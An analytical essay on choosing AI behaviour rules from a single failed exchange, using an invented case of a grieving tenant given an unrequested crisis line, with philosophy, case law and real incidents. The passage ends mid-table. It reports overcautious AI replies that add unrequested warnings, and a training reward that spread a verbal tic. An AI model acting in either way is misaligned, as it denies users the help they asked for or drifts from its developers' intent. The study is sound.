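# Choosing a general AI behaviour rule from one failed conversation

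## From a failed exchange to a rule: the problem and an example

A specification, or spec, is a document in which an AI developer sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers the models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* covers the Claude models. Specs include behaviour rules, which are general instructions for a class of situations, such as "never help anyone build a biological weapon" or "reply in the language the user writes in". A conversation that went wrong is one of the things that prompt developers to revise their specs.

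A conversation is a single event, but a rule applies to many conversations that nobody has seen yet. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which ones it should cover. The failed conversation gives little help with this, because it fits a ban that affects almost nothing else, a principle for every conversation the model will ever have, and many rules in between. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible conclusions.

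### The note to the landlord

In an invented case, a user tells a chatbot that their dog has died, that they cannot stop crying, and that they need two lines asking their landlord to accept the rent on Friday. The model urges the user to see a therapist, gives a crisis line number, and only then writes the note. The user complains that they got a hotline when they had asked for two lines to a landlord.

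This is a failed exchange, meaning one conversation, or one reply in it, that a user or reviewer judges to be wrong. The note itself may have been perfectly good. Suppose that the developer's staff read the complaint, agree with it, and want a rule that will stop it happening again. They come up with five:

- **Rule A.** Give no crisis line when someone mentions a dead pet and asks for a note.
- **Rule B.** Give no advice about feelings in writing tasks.
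- **Rule C.** Suggest professional help only where there are signs of risk.
- **Rule D.** Never add advice that the user did not request.
- **Rule E.** Respond to what the person needs.

Each of these candidate rules would have prevented the failure under discussion, though two would do so only under certain conditions. Rule A, taken literally, removes the hotline number but leaves in the mention of a therapist, so it works only if the hotline was the problem. Rule E works only if whoever applies it agrees that this person needed a note. Someone who believed that a stranger in tears needs a therapist above all could have written the faulty reply while trying to follow rule E.

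Rule C resembles a default that Anthropic lists for its models. In conversations about personal struggles, the model suggests professional help unless a user or developer asks it not to. A user who just wants to vent can turn the suggestion off, as long as there are no indicators of risk. Rule C instead starts with the suggestion off and turns it on only when signs of risk appear. The grieving tenant had not declined anything, so Anthropic's default would apply if asking for a note to a landlord counts as discussing a personal struggle, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it does.

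Rules D and E conflict in a way that OpenAI addressed when it revised its spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend. In a passage of the new spec that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Rule D risks the first error and rule E the second. OpenAI says the model may raise a consideration the user has overlooked, when appropriate, but must then leave the decision to the user. So a sentence of sympathy and a light mention of support might be fine, but a lecture before the note probably isn't.

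Anthropic asks for a similar weighing, and its example resembles the landlord's. A user says their boss will fire them if they can't fix some code. Claude should attend to the user's wellbeing as well as the immediate request, so it might notice the stress and consider whether to address it, but Anthropic doesn't say that it should address it.

### When a rule applies and what it demands

The five rules differ in scope, meaning the situations where a rule applies and how much conduct it requires or forbids there.

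Rule A is narrow in both respects. It applies to people with dead pets who want notes, and it forbids one thing. Rule B applies to every writing task, including wedding speeches and resignation letters, and forbids a whole category of remarks. Rules D and E are universal rules, meaning they apply in every conversation. Rule D forbids unrequested advice of any kind. Read strictly, it would stop a model from mentioning a second bug while fixing the one the user asked about, even though Anthropic wants Claude to mention it. Rule E leaves the conduct almost entirely to judgment. Rule C is a conditional rule, so it applies only when a stated condition holds. It permits suggesting professional help when there are signs of risk, and the difficulty becomes deciding what counts as a sign.

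A rule that applies everywhere need not demand much, but it often seems to, so it is easy to confuse how widely a rule applies with how much it demands. For example, Claude should by default reply in the user's language in practically every conversation, which is a modest requirement. By contrast, when there is a risk to human life, Anthropic wants Claude by default to always refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the business that deployed it has instructed. Few conversations involve such a risk, but in those that do, the requirement is about as firm as a default can be.

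The distinction matters in the landlord case because a developer can reduce either how often the rule applies or how much it asks for each time. Rules A, B and C all make the offending advice rarer. A developer could instead have the rule apply just as often but ask for less. The assistant would write the note first, then add one sentence about support, and leave out the phone number unless something in the message called for it. None of the five candidates does this, and a reviewer who thinks only about when the rule should apply will probably never consider it.

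Overfitting and overgeneralisation are two ways to get a rule's scope wrong. Overfitting, a term borrowed from statistics, means tying a rule to incidental details of the failure, so that it misses other cases with the same fault. Rule A risks this because it doesn't cover a user whose grandmother has died. Overgeneralisation means applying a rule in situations where the reason for it does not hold, and rule D seems most likely to lead to this.

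### The faulty reply as an earlier fix

The model may have been following a rule rather than simply blundering. Suppose that some months before, a different user wrote about a practical problem and let slip that they were in real danger. The model solved the practical problem and offered nothing else. The developer was understandably horrified and wrote a rule that the model should always recommend professional help on emotional topics.

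On this history, the model's reply to the tenant followed the earlier rule, which calls for recommending professional help on emotional topics. A dead dog and uncontrollable crying make an emotional topic. The fault lies in the rule. Whoever wrote it had a person at risk in mind, but the condition "emotional topics" covers nearly everyone who is sad. Adding rule A would keep that condition and make an exception only for pets. The earlier rule is invented, but Anthropic uses almost the same sentence as its example of a narrow instruction that could teach a model something bad about its own character.

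Real developers have faced this kind of pressure. OpenAI has reported that a court coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intend to file more. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company worked with more than 170 mental-health experts to teach its model to recognise distress and guide people to professional care "when appropriate". It reports a 65 to 80 per cent reduction in replies that fell short of the company's standards. The invented rule lacks the qualification "when appropriate".

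Users also complain about too much caution. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update of 3 March 2026 reduced unnecessary dead ends and caveats in direct response to user feedback. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) then describes changes meant to catch danger that emerges gradually, through subtle cues. There is no good basis for concluding that the October work caused the complaints behind the March update, since OpenAI draws no such link and caveats cover far more than crisis lines. But the sequence makes it plausible that a developer will hear about too little help and too much help within the same few months, from different people who are each right about their own conversation.

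### Where a fix can go

Once the staff have settled on a rule, they have to choose where to put it. There are four main places, and the same rule can have a different scope in each.

The spec is the most visible of these. Adding rule C there changes the developer's public intentions but does not by itself change the model's replies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation", written primarily for people and usually aimed zero to three months ahead of the present. Whoever writes a new rule must also decide whether it is a hard rule or a default that users and developers can override. Anthropic also has more specific guidelines beneath its constitution. One use it suggests for them is clarifying where to draw lines on medical, legal or psychological advice when Claude is too conservative to serve users well, which is roughly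 the tenant's complaint.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. A developer can add a line to it without retraining the model. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through what it called a system prompt update. But a line in ChatGPT's system prompt doesn't affect products that other companies build on the same model with their own prompts.

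Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on selected examples or rewards. When using examples, staff collect or write good replies to messages like the tenant's, and training makes the model more likely to reply in similar ways. The examples need not state the rule, so its scope in practice depends on the pattern the model picks up from them. If every example features a bereaved pet owner, staff who meant to teach rule C may teach something closer to rule A.

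With rewards, the model produces replies, a scoring process rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Anthropic's account of how it protects users' wellbeing describes training Claude this way on sensitive topics, with scores that draw on feedback from real people and on data the company generates from its thinking about Claude's character. The rule the model learns therefore depends on the scoring. If raters mark down every reply to a sad user that lacks a crisis line, they impose the old rule about emotional topics, and a carefully worded rule C in the spec will not undo it.

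Some of what users see comes from outside the model. Anthropic has product features that identify when someone may need professional support and direct them to it. If one of these features had supplied the crisis line, none of the five rules would have removed it.

Developers often use several of these places at once. In October 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to detect distress better (3 October), then extended the self-harm section of its spec to cover signs of delusion and mania (27 October). OpenAI gives four reasons why its models do not fully match its spec: training lags behind the text, training sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, training does not cover every situation that arises in real use, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers elsewhere. A model whose spec already contained rule C could therefore have given the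 tenant the same reply.

### What prompts a change to a spec

OpenAI names four recurring inputs that drive most updates to its spec:

- public issues and feedback, which include confusions, edge cases and failures, whether in the wording of the spec or in the behaviour of the models;
- internal issues, meaning patterns that staff see in development and testing, such as ambiguous passages that reasonable readers would apply differently;
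- changes in the company's behaviour and safety policies;
- new capabilities and products, such as autonomous agents or services for users under 18.

The tenant's complaint would arrive by the first route. OpenAI describes internal issues in terms of patterns, while a public report can be a single edge case, and the temptation to build a rule on one conversation is strongest with public reports. A developer can also ask people what they want without waiting for something to go wrong. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with its spec, and adopted some changes where they did not.

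Users may not complain about most failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They counted a failure as invisible when the user gave no overt sign that something had gone wrong. The model labelled 62,557 conversations as failures of some kind, of which 12 per cent were visible, 79 per cent invisible and 9 per cent mixed.

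The 79 per cent figure needs some care because in 63 per cent of all the conversations the user sent only one message, and a user who never writes again cannot complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50 per cent. They also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old messages and found far fewer failures, though most were still invisible. But each test stopped after the model's first reply, so a failure had almost no chance to become visible. The 50 per cent figure is safer, and even at that rate, anyone who relies on complaints would miss half the failures.

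Some failures may also be less likely than others to prompt a complaint. The tenant saw at once that the reply was full of things they hadn't asked for, and was annoyed enough to write back. If someone in danger asks for the same two lines, gets them promptly and closes the window, their conversation looks like a success, so it is less likely to reach the people choosing between rules A and E.

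## Why one failure cannot select a rule

The staff choosing between rules A and E have one complaint in front of them, and they agree with it. That isn't enough to tell them which rule to write. The argument for this is short:

1. The failed exchange shows that one reply was wrong in one situation.
2. Many rules forbid that reply in that situation.
3. Those rules disagree about other situations.
4. So the failed exchange alone does not favour one of them over the rest.

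The opening premise can look too modest. People who read about the dog and the hotline may feel that they have learned something about grief, or about chatbots that lecture. Perhaps they have, but they saw only one reply to one message and inferred the rest. Many rules forbid that reply, and the staff came up with five in one sitting. We still need to show that these rules lead to different results on other messages. If they led to the same result on every message, they would be one rule in five wordings, and the staff could choose between them on style.

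In one new message, a user who shows signs of suicidal thinking might ask for a note to the landlord about the rent, with no pet involved. In another, a programmer might ask for a small edit in a file that also contains a security hole.

| Rule | Suicidal thinking, note to the landlord: may the model add a crisis line? | Small code edit, security hole: may the model mention the hole? |
|---|---|---|
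| A. No crisis line when someone mentions a dead pet and asks for a note | Yes. There is no dead pet, so the rule does not apply | Yes. The rule does not apply |
| B. No advice about feelings in writing tasks | No | Yes. The hole has nothing to do with feelings |
| C. Professional help only where there are signs of risk | Yes. There are signs of risk | Yes. The rule concerns only professional help |
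| D. No advice that the user did not request | No | No |
| E. Respond to what the person needs | It must, if this person needs one | It must, if the programmer needs to know |

Rules B and D would have satisfied the tenant, but both withhold a crisis line from someone who may badly need it. Rule D also leaves the programmer with a security hole that the model has detected.

Every pair of rules except A and C disagrees on at least one of these two messages. A and C disagree if the original message is changed so that the tenant's grandmother has died and nothing suggests danger. Rule A then allows the hotline and rule C forbids it.

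Rules A and B conflict because the staff are also deciding where the prohibition should stop. A model could obey both rules if they were only prohibitions, but the staff can't forbid one behaviour and leave everything else as it was while also forbidding a good deal more.

### What the argument leaves open

If the staff are right about the failed exchange, no rule that required the hotline in that situation can stand as written, including the earlier rule about recommending professional help on every emotional topic. But more than one rule remains possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a similar example, in which someone spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. They cannot have bought six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

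The argument also doesn't show that the surviving rules are equally good. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan accepts that any finite body of evidence follows logically from indefinitely many theories that contradict one another. He calls this an extraordinarily weak thesis because it concerns only what deductive logic can settle. He argues that it doesn't follow that the theories all have equal support, or that it is equally rational to believe any of them. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) calls the general thesis that evidence must always underdetermine theory little more than speculation, and says it rests on an impoverished account of how people reason from evidence.

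Both criticisms address a much bigger claim than the one about the tenant. Laudan and Norton defend the power of a whole body of scientific evidence, together with good methods for weighing it, while the staff have only one conversation. The staff may well have other grounds for preferring rule C to rule A, such as simplicity or the purpose of crisis lines, but those grounds do not come from the failed conversation.

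The tenant's case is also easier than some that worry philosophers. The encyclopedia distinguishes theories that current evidence cannot separate from theories that no possible evidence could separate. Rules A to E are the first kind, because a verdict on the suicidal tenant would immediately eliminate some of them. But a physicist can get a result by running an experiment, whereas the staff have to decide for themselves whether the hotline belongs in that conversation.

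### Counting the candidates

Five rules may give the impression that the choice is small. A count shows how much larger it is, even for a toy description of the message. Suppose that the staff record only five yes/no features:

- the user mentions a dead pet;
- the user reports crying;
- the user asks for a piece of writing;
- the user specifies its length;
- the user shows no sign of being at risk.

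The tenant's message has all five features. Each feature can be present or absent, so the tenant's situation is one of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible ones.

The staff could write a condition for "give no crisis line" by either requiring or ignoring each feature on the list. That gives 32 possible conditions, and all of them fit the failed exchange because the tenant's message has every feature on the list. A condition that required a feature to be absent would not fit the tenant's message.

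| Features required | Number of conditions | Situations each one covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 |
| 1 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

Rule A requires a dead pet and a piece of writing, so it covers 8 situations. Rule B requires only the writing and Rule C requires only the absence of risk, so each covers 16. Rule D ignores all five features. Rule E can't be counted this way because it depends on what a person needs, which is not one of the five features.

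The 32 conditions cover only when a rule applies. The staff could also choose whether it forbids the phone number, both the phone number and the mention of a therapist, or any unrequested advice. Three options for each condition make 96 rules, though the rules that forbid only the phone number work only if the number was the problem.

The conditions so far have all had a simple form. If a rule may instead cover any group of the 32 situations, there are 2³² possible groups, because each situation is either in the group or out of it. Half of these groups include the tenant's situation, so 2³¹, or 2,147,483,648, rules fit the failed exchange. A sixth feature would raise the number to 2⁶³, or about nine quintillion.

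For any other situation, such as the one that differs from the tenant's only in that no pet has died, exactly half of the two billion rules apply. Someone who gave every grouping an equal chance would therefore put the probability that a hotline is wrong there at 50 per cent both before and after reading the complaint, so they would have learned nothing about the next conversation.

The result is different if the staff consider only tidy conditions, which can require each feature, require its absence, or ignore it. There are 243 of these. Someone who thought them all equally likely would start with a 32 in 243 chance, or about 13 per cent, that the rule covers the situation without the pet. After reading the complaint, they would put the chance at 16 in 32, or 50 per cent, so they would have learned something about a similar message. The evidence is the same as before, but the result differs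 because the staff decided in advance which kinds of rule to consider.

### Goodman's riddle

Most of the two billion rules are silly, but the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that it is surprisingly hard to explain why.

In Goodman's example, every emerald examined so far is green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman then invented the word "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if someone examines it before a certain future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue, so the same observations fit the claim that all emeralds are grue. But the two claims contradict each other about any emerald first examined after *t*, which is grue only if it is blue. Anyone can make up infinitely many more words like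 "grue".

The landlord case also fits a rule that leaves crisis lines out of all writing tasks until the end of 2027 and puts one in every writing task after that. This rule would have prevented the failure just as well as rule B. No one would propose it, but nothing in the tenant's complaint is a reason to reject it.

Rudolf Carnap objected to Goodman that respectable predicates do not refer to particular times or places, which would make a rule defective if it mentions a date. Goodman answered that whether a predicate refers to a time depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before *t*, and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", those are the plain words, and "green" needs a date because it means grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or logic marks one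 as the right one.

The count of 32 conditions has the same weakness. A message could be called "matched" if it both mentions a dead pet and asks for writing, or does neither. The tenant's message is matched. Staff who started with "dead pet" and "matched" on their list could still define a request for writing, but the definition would be clumsy: a message that is matched and mentions a dead pet, or is not matched and mentions none. They would also have a different set of 32 tidy conditions that fit the failed exchange. One of their simplest rules would be "give no crisis line in matched messages". It would cover the tenant and a lonely user who wants to talk, but not a user who wants a cover letter.

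Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. When two hypotheses have the same record, he favours the one whose words people have used more in past predictions, so "green" is preferred to "grue". This describes human habits more than it justifies them, but it does explain why no one on the staff suggests a rule about matched messages.

Entrenchment doesn't help the staff choose among rules A to E, though, because "writing task", "signs of risk" and "advice" are all ordinary terms with a long history of use. Goodman held that if two conflicting hypotheses both fit the evidence and neither has better-entrenched words, neither justifies a prediction. The riddle therefore adds artificial rivals to the natural ones, and the usual way of removing the artificial ones still leaves the staff with all five rules. The riddle may matter more in fine-tuning, where the model may learn a pattern that no one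 would have put into words.

### The same problem in case law

Lawyers in common-law countries have long worked on this problem, because a single judgment of a higher court binds the courts below it. A judgment settles one dispute on one set of facts, and later courts have to work out what it requires when the facts differ. The binding part is the *ratio decidendi*, Latin for "reason for deciding", and lawyers have never fully agreed on how to find it.

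In 1930 the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart proposed finding the principle of a case by identifying the facts the judge treated as material and the decision based on them. *Ratio Decidendi* (Lücke, 1989) illustrates this method with *Hambrook v Stokes*, in which a woman died of shock after seeing a car accident that threatened her child, and her husband recovered damages. Goodhart said the judge may or may not have treated the fact that she was the child's mother as material, and that this determines whether a bystander's family could also have recovered. In his view, judges create law through this choice of facts.

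The Australian scholar Julius Stone thought it an illusion that one case could stand for one *ratio*. He welcomed what he called "leeways of choice" because they let the law adapt. Lücke disagrees and defends a revised version of Goodhart's theory, in which later judges reason by analogy from the actual facts of the precedent instead of deducing results from a general class of facts.

The outcome of this argument matters little for the landlord case. Goodhart's method works only if a judge has treated some facts as material and others as immaterial. The tenant didn't do this, so the staff would have to sort the facts themselves. A developer following Lücke's version might skip the rule and just tell the model to treat similar conversations similarly. The model would then have to decide whether a dead grandmother is similar to a dead dog, and whether a suicidal tenant is similar to a grieving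 one.

American constitutional lawyers call this the problem of levels of generality. Tribe and Dorf (1990), in *Levels of Generality in the Definition of Rights*, begin with *Griswold v Connecticut*, the 1965 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on using contraceptives. The right the Court recognised could be described as a right to use contraception or as a broader right to make decisions about having children. A more abstract description is more likely to cover the next claim. The article *Finding Rights Specifically* quotes Justice David Souter's similar point that how broadly a lawyer or judge states competing principles "will have much to do with the outcome".

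The best example in Tribe and Dorf's article is *Bowers v Hardwick*, a 1986 challenge to Georgia's sodomy law. The majority and the dissenters worked from the same precedents on family, marriage, contraception and abortion. The majority read the contraception and abortion cases as protecting decisions about whether to have a child, which did not cover Hardwick. The dissenters thought the precedents protected control over one's intimate associations, which included his. Tribe and Dorf concede that both readings are at least arguably reasonable, even though Tribe had argued Hardwick's side before the Court.

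Tribe and Dorf show that the majority's version covers some cases that the dissenters' version, though it seems broader, does not. One is a woman who wants to use a sperm bank, who is deciding whether to have a child but has no intimate association with the donor. Rules B and C also each cover cases that the other does not. Rule B covers advice about feelings in a wedding speech, while rule C covers long conversations about sadness in which nobody asks for any writing. On the list of five features, each rule covers 16 situations, 8 of which they share.

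This is a problem for the advice to always adopt the narrowest rule that would have prevented the failure. Justice Antonin Scalia suggested something similar for constitutional rights in *Michael H. v Gerald D.*, a case about the biological father of a child whose mother was married to another man. He proposed that the Court consult the most specific tradition that protects or denies the claimed right. If there was no tradition about fathers in that position, the Court should look at traditions about biological fathers in general. Tribe and Dorf ask why that should be the next step, since the Court could equally ignore the father's sex and look at how the law treats any parent of a child conceived in adultery.

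Five yes-or-no features produce 32 possible situations. The narrowest condition requires all five features and covers only one situation, which makes it nearly useless as a rule. Dropping one feature gives five possible conditions, each covering two situations, and nothing in the failed exchange favours one over the others. The staff must choose which feature to drop, so they still have to decide which facts matter.

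### "The complaint comes with a reason"

Real complaints usually include a reason as well as a judgment that the response was bad. The tenant objected to being given a hotline after asking for a two-line message to a landlord, and a reason like this can rule out some of the possible rules.

A counterexample can be repaired in more than one way, and understanding why the original claim failed can help in choosing between the repairs. Tribe and Dorf use geometry to explain how the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos thought a theorem should be repaired. According to the theorem, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. But a triangle on a globe with one corner at the north pole and two on the equator has a 90-degree angle at each equatorial corner, so its total is larger. A lazy repair is to say that the theorem holds except on spheres. A better one is to go through the proof, find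 that it relies on Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, and restrict the theorem to surfaces where that postulate holds. This repair also covers other curved surfaces for which nobody has yet raised a counterexample.

The earlier rule about emotional topics presumably had a rationale too. People who raise such topics may be in danger, and people in danger should hear about professional help. The tenant's case suggests that the inference from emotion to danger is faulty. Rule A keeps that inference and merely adds an exception for pets, while Rule C applies only when there are signs of danger. If the staff accept this diagnosis, they have good reason to prefer C to A.

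Tribe and Dorf point out that law differs from mathematics in how counterexamples can be answered. No one can insist that the angles of a triangle drawn on a globe add up to 180 degrees, but a lawyer can deny that a supposed counterexample is one. Similarly, a staff member might argue that somebody who cannot stop crying is in enough danger to justify a hotline referral, and the rationale would still hold.

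The reason may also be as ambiguous as the failure. The tenant might have been objecting to unrequested advice, to being treated as a suicide risk, or to having to scroll past a phone number to reach the note. These objections point towards rule D, rule C, and a rule about putting the note first, respectively. Judges have the same difficulty with much longer explanations. Tribe and Dorf imagine law students debating whether *Griswold* would have come out differently if it had concerned abortion. Some students cite the opinion's passage about police searching marital bedrooms and conclude that the case is about the home, while others cite its passages about the marriage relationship and conclude that it reaches further.

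Even a clear statement of principle may not settle a rule's scope. The article *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* examines several grounds for refusing to equate what a case decided with the rule the judge formulated, including that the rule may be too wide or too narrow. As Lücke notes, judges often state their principles too broadly and later courts have to narrow them. Lord Denning stated one too broadly in 1947, in a case about a landlord's promise to accept reduced rent, and the Court of Appeal narrowed it in 1951. By contrast, the whole judgment in *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864) was one sentence in favour of the defendants, and lawyers have debated its effect ever since. A user who presses the thumbs-down button and leaves likewise gives the developer a verdict without reasons.

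This objection is partly right. A stated reason is further evidence, and it can eliminate nearly all of the two billion groupings. But it will often leave the staff with two or three sensible rules that give different results for the suicidal tenant.

### "People agree on most extensions"

In practice, nobody on the staff will argue that the rule should cover dogs but not cats. Case law has many examples of this sort of agreement. In the House of Lords case *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v Stevenson* (1932), a woman had drunk ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposed snail. A Scottish court had already heard a case about a mouse in a ginger-beer bottle. The Lord Justice-Clerk, a senior Scottish judge, could see no material difference between the mouse and the snail, in an opinion reproduced by the Scottish Council of Law Reporting.

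Tribe and Dorf point out that nearly everyone would consider the race of the parties in *Griswold* inessential and the intimacy of the act essential. They attribute this agreement to a shared sense of what is relevant. The earlier decisions do not logically exclude a rule that protects only rights whose names begin with a vowel, which would cover abortion but not contraception. Everyone would find this rule absurd because they share a sense that spelling is irrelevant. Such judgments vary with time and place. In colonial Salem, for example, unusual growths on the body counted as evidence of witchcraft.

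This is a good answer to Goodman's artificial rules, because it shows that the staff can ignore them in practice even though the failed exchange does not exclude them. It is a weaker answer to the choice between rules A to E, because people tend to disagree where the choice matters. Judges could easily treat a mouse like a snail, but the House of Lords was divided on whether the woman had a case against the manufacturer at all, and she won by three votes to two, according to the Supreme Court of Western Australia.

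Even if the staff agree on 28 of the 32 situations and are unsure about only four, that still leaves 16 (2⁴) possible rules. If one of those four involves a tenant who may be suicidal, agreement on the other 28 does not settle how the AI should respond to that tenant.

### "Some failures are so grave that the rule seems obvious"

The tenant's complaint was about an annoyance. If a model had instead helped someone build a biological weapon, it would seem perverse for the developer to say that the failure fits many rules rather than simply write "never do that".

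An AI that has helped someone develop a biological weapon should refuse close repetitions of that request. But a general rule also needs a scope. It could extend to a vaccine researcher who asks how a pathogen spreads, a student writing about the history of germ warfare, or a novelist who wants a plausible laboratory scene. The severity of the failure makes it more urgent to decide whether the rule should cover these cases, but it isn't enough to settle them.

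The gravity of a failure is a reason to accept more mistakes on the side of caution. If missing a dangerous request is a thousand times as bad as refusing a harmless one, a developer should refuse whenever the chance of danger is above roughly one in a thousand. This argument supports a broad rule, and it may be decisive for weapons. But to apply it, the developer has to know how likely the researcher's message and the student's are to be dangerous, and neither likelihood can be estimated from the original failure.

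The seriousness of a failure can also mislead people who are choosing a rule. The earlier rule about emotional topics responded to a serious failure and must have seemed obvious that afternoon. But many other rules would also have prevented that failure, and this one led to the tenant's complaint.

When the right rule is obvious after a failure, it is often because everyone accepted it beforehand. Developers do not need a disaster to learn that their models should not help build biological weapons. If the spec already contained that rule and the model broke it, rewriting the rule may not be the right response.

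## Whether the failure calls for a rule at all

The staff have been arguing about which rule to write, on the assumption that the lack of a good rule caused the tenant's complaint. They may be wrong about that. A developer who expects a good reply is relying on at least six things:

- the spec has a rule for the situation;
- no other rule gets in the way;
- the model applies the rules properly;
- the model has the facts it needs;
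- nothing else in its training pushes it towards a bad reply;
- the reply is typical of what the model writes when it gets that message.

When the reply turns out badly, at least one of these six assumptions is false, but the reply doesn't show which. The failed exchange rules out only one of the 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of true and false assumptions, the one in which all six are true.

This is the Duhem-Quine thesis, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. A hypothesis predicts something only in combination with other hypotheses and background beliefs, so a failed prediction counts against the whole set. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this "holist underdetermination" and distinguishes it from the problem of several theories fitting the same evidence. The staff had the latter problem with rules A to E.

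Astronomers met the Duhem-Quine problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. They kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so some of them proposed another unknown planet, which they named Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and the error this time was in Newton's theory.

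Quine drew a much stronger conclusion, which Laudan reports as saying that a scientist can hold on to any theory "come what may". The staff don't need such a strong claim. They can check several of their six assumptions in an afternoon by reading the spec and the system prompt and resending the tenant's message.

### Six diagnoses

Each assumption corresponds to a diagnosis, and each diagnosis calls for a different fix.

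| Diagnosis | What might have happened to the tenant | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | The spec had nothing on unrequested advice about feelings | Write a rule |
| Bad rule | The model followed the old rule about professional help on emotional topics | Amend or delete that rule |
| Good rule misapplied | The spec already had rule C, but the model took crying over a dog as a sign of risk | Keep the rule and train on examples of what counts as risk |
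| Missing context | The tenant had mentioned seeing a therapist in an earlier conversation that the model couldn't see | Give the model the fact |
| Training side effect | Raters rewarded warm replies, which often happened to include a hotline | Change the rewards or the training data |
| Chance | The model writes the note straight away in 49 attempts out of 50 | Measure how often it fails, and perhaps change nothing |

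A failure calls for a new rule only if it happened because a rule was missing. A chance failure may still be harmful, though. A fault that appears in one reply out of 50 would appear 20,000 times in a million such conversations, and if it were dangerous, the developer would have to reduce the rate.

Anthropic has handled missing context by supplying a fact. In June 2026 it suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. This happened too late for Claude Opus 5 to have learned about it in training. Anthropic put a notice in the model's system prompt with the dates and a link to the company's statement, and the blogger Simon Willison reproduces the notice. A general rule about admitting ignorance of recent events would have been a poor substitute for this information.

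People can diagnose the same failure differently. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic remarks and called itself MechaHitler. Willison's best guess was that the cause was two lines in its system prompt, including an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Ian Bicking replied that a change of prompt could not push other companies' models that far, so xAI must have a looser approach to safety. A later statement from Grok's account attributed the remarks to different lines, which xAI had not published. Deleting the two lines would have been enough if Willison was right, but if Bicking was right, another careless line could have caused a similar failure.

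More data doesn't always show what caused a failure. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that Stella Laurenzo, AMD's AI director, analysed over 6,800 coding sessions and found that Anthropic's coding tool had become worse at about the time an update began hiding the model's reasoning. Anthropic replied that the update changed only what users could see, and pointed instead to the model's default effort level, which users can raise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. If children who play violent video games are more aggressive, the games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or something like bullying may cause both.

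### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually full account of one diagnosis. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began to check for specific verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases didn't look especially alarming at the time. A rule written that week would probably have been about tone, since users had complained about the model's tone.

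A few months later GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise. Staff found that mentions of the creatures were especially common among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up an internet fashion, the word should have appeared more evenly across personalities.

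The system prompt for Nerdy included a request for playful language, which explained some of this. To look for other causes, staff compared replies to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to the replies with goblins or gremlins in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

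But a third of the mentions came from conversations without Nerdy, where that reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked both groups during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy conversations to the others, probably through a feedback loop. Training rewarded playful replies, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Some of those replies were then used for later fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. The parallel rise doesn't prove this, but OpenAI also found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as we would expect if there were such a loop.

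So the cause was a side effect of training. A single conversation could not have revealed it, because one "little goblin" in one answer looks harmless or even charming. OpenAI needed counts across models, personalities and training runs.

### What each goblin fix covered

OpenAI made four changes, with very different scopes.

| Fix | Where it took effect | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the system prompt | GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | The same model's habit everywhere else |
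| Retiring Nerdy | ChatGPT conversations that used it | The third of mentions that came from other conversations |
| Removing the reward | Models trained afterwards | Finished models, and goblins already in the training data |
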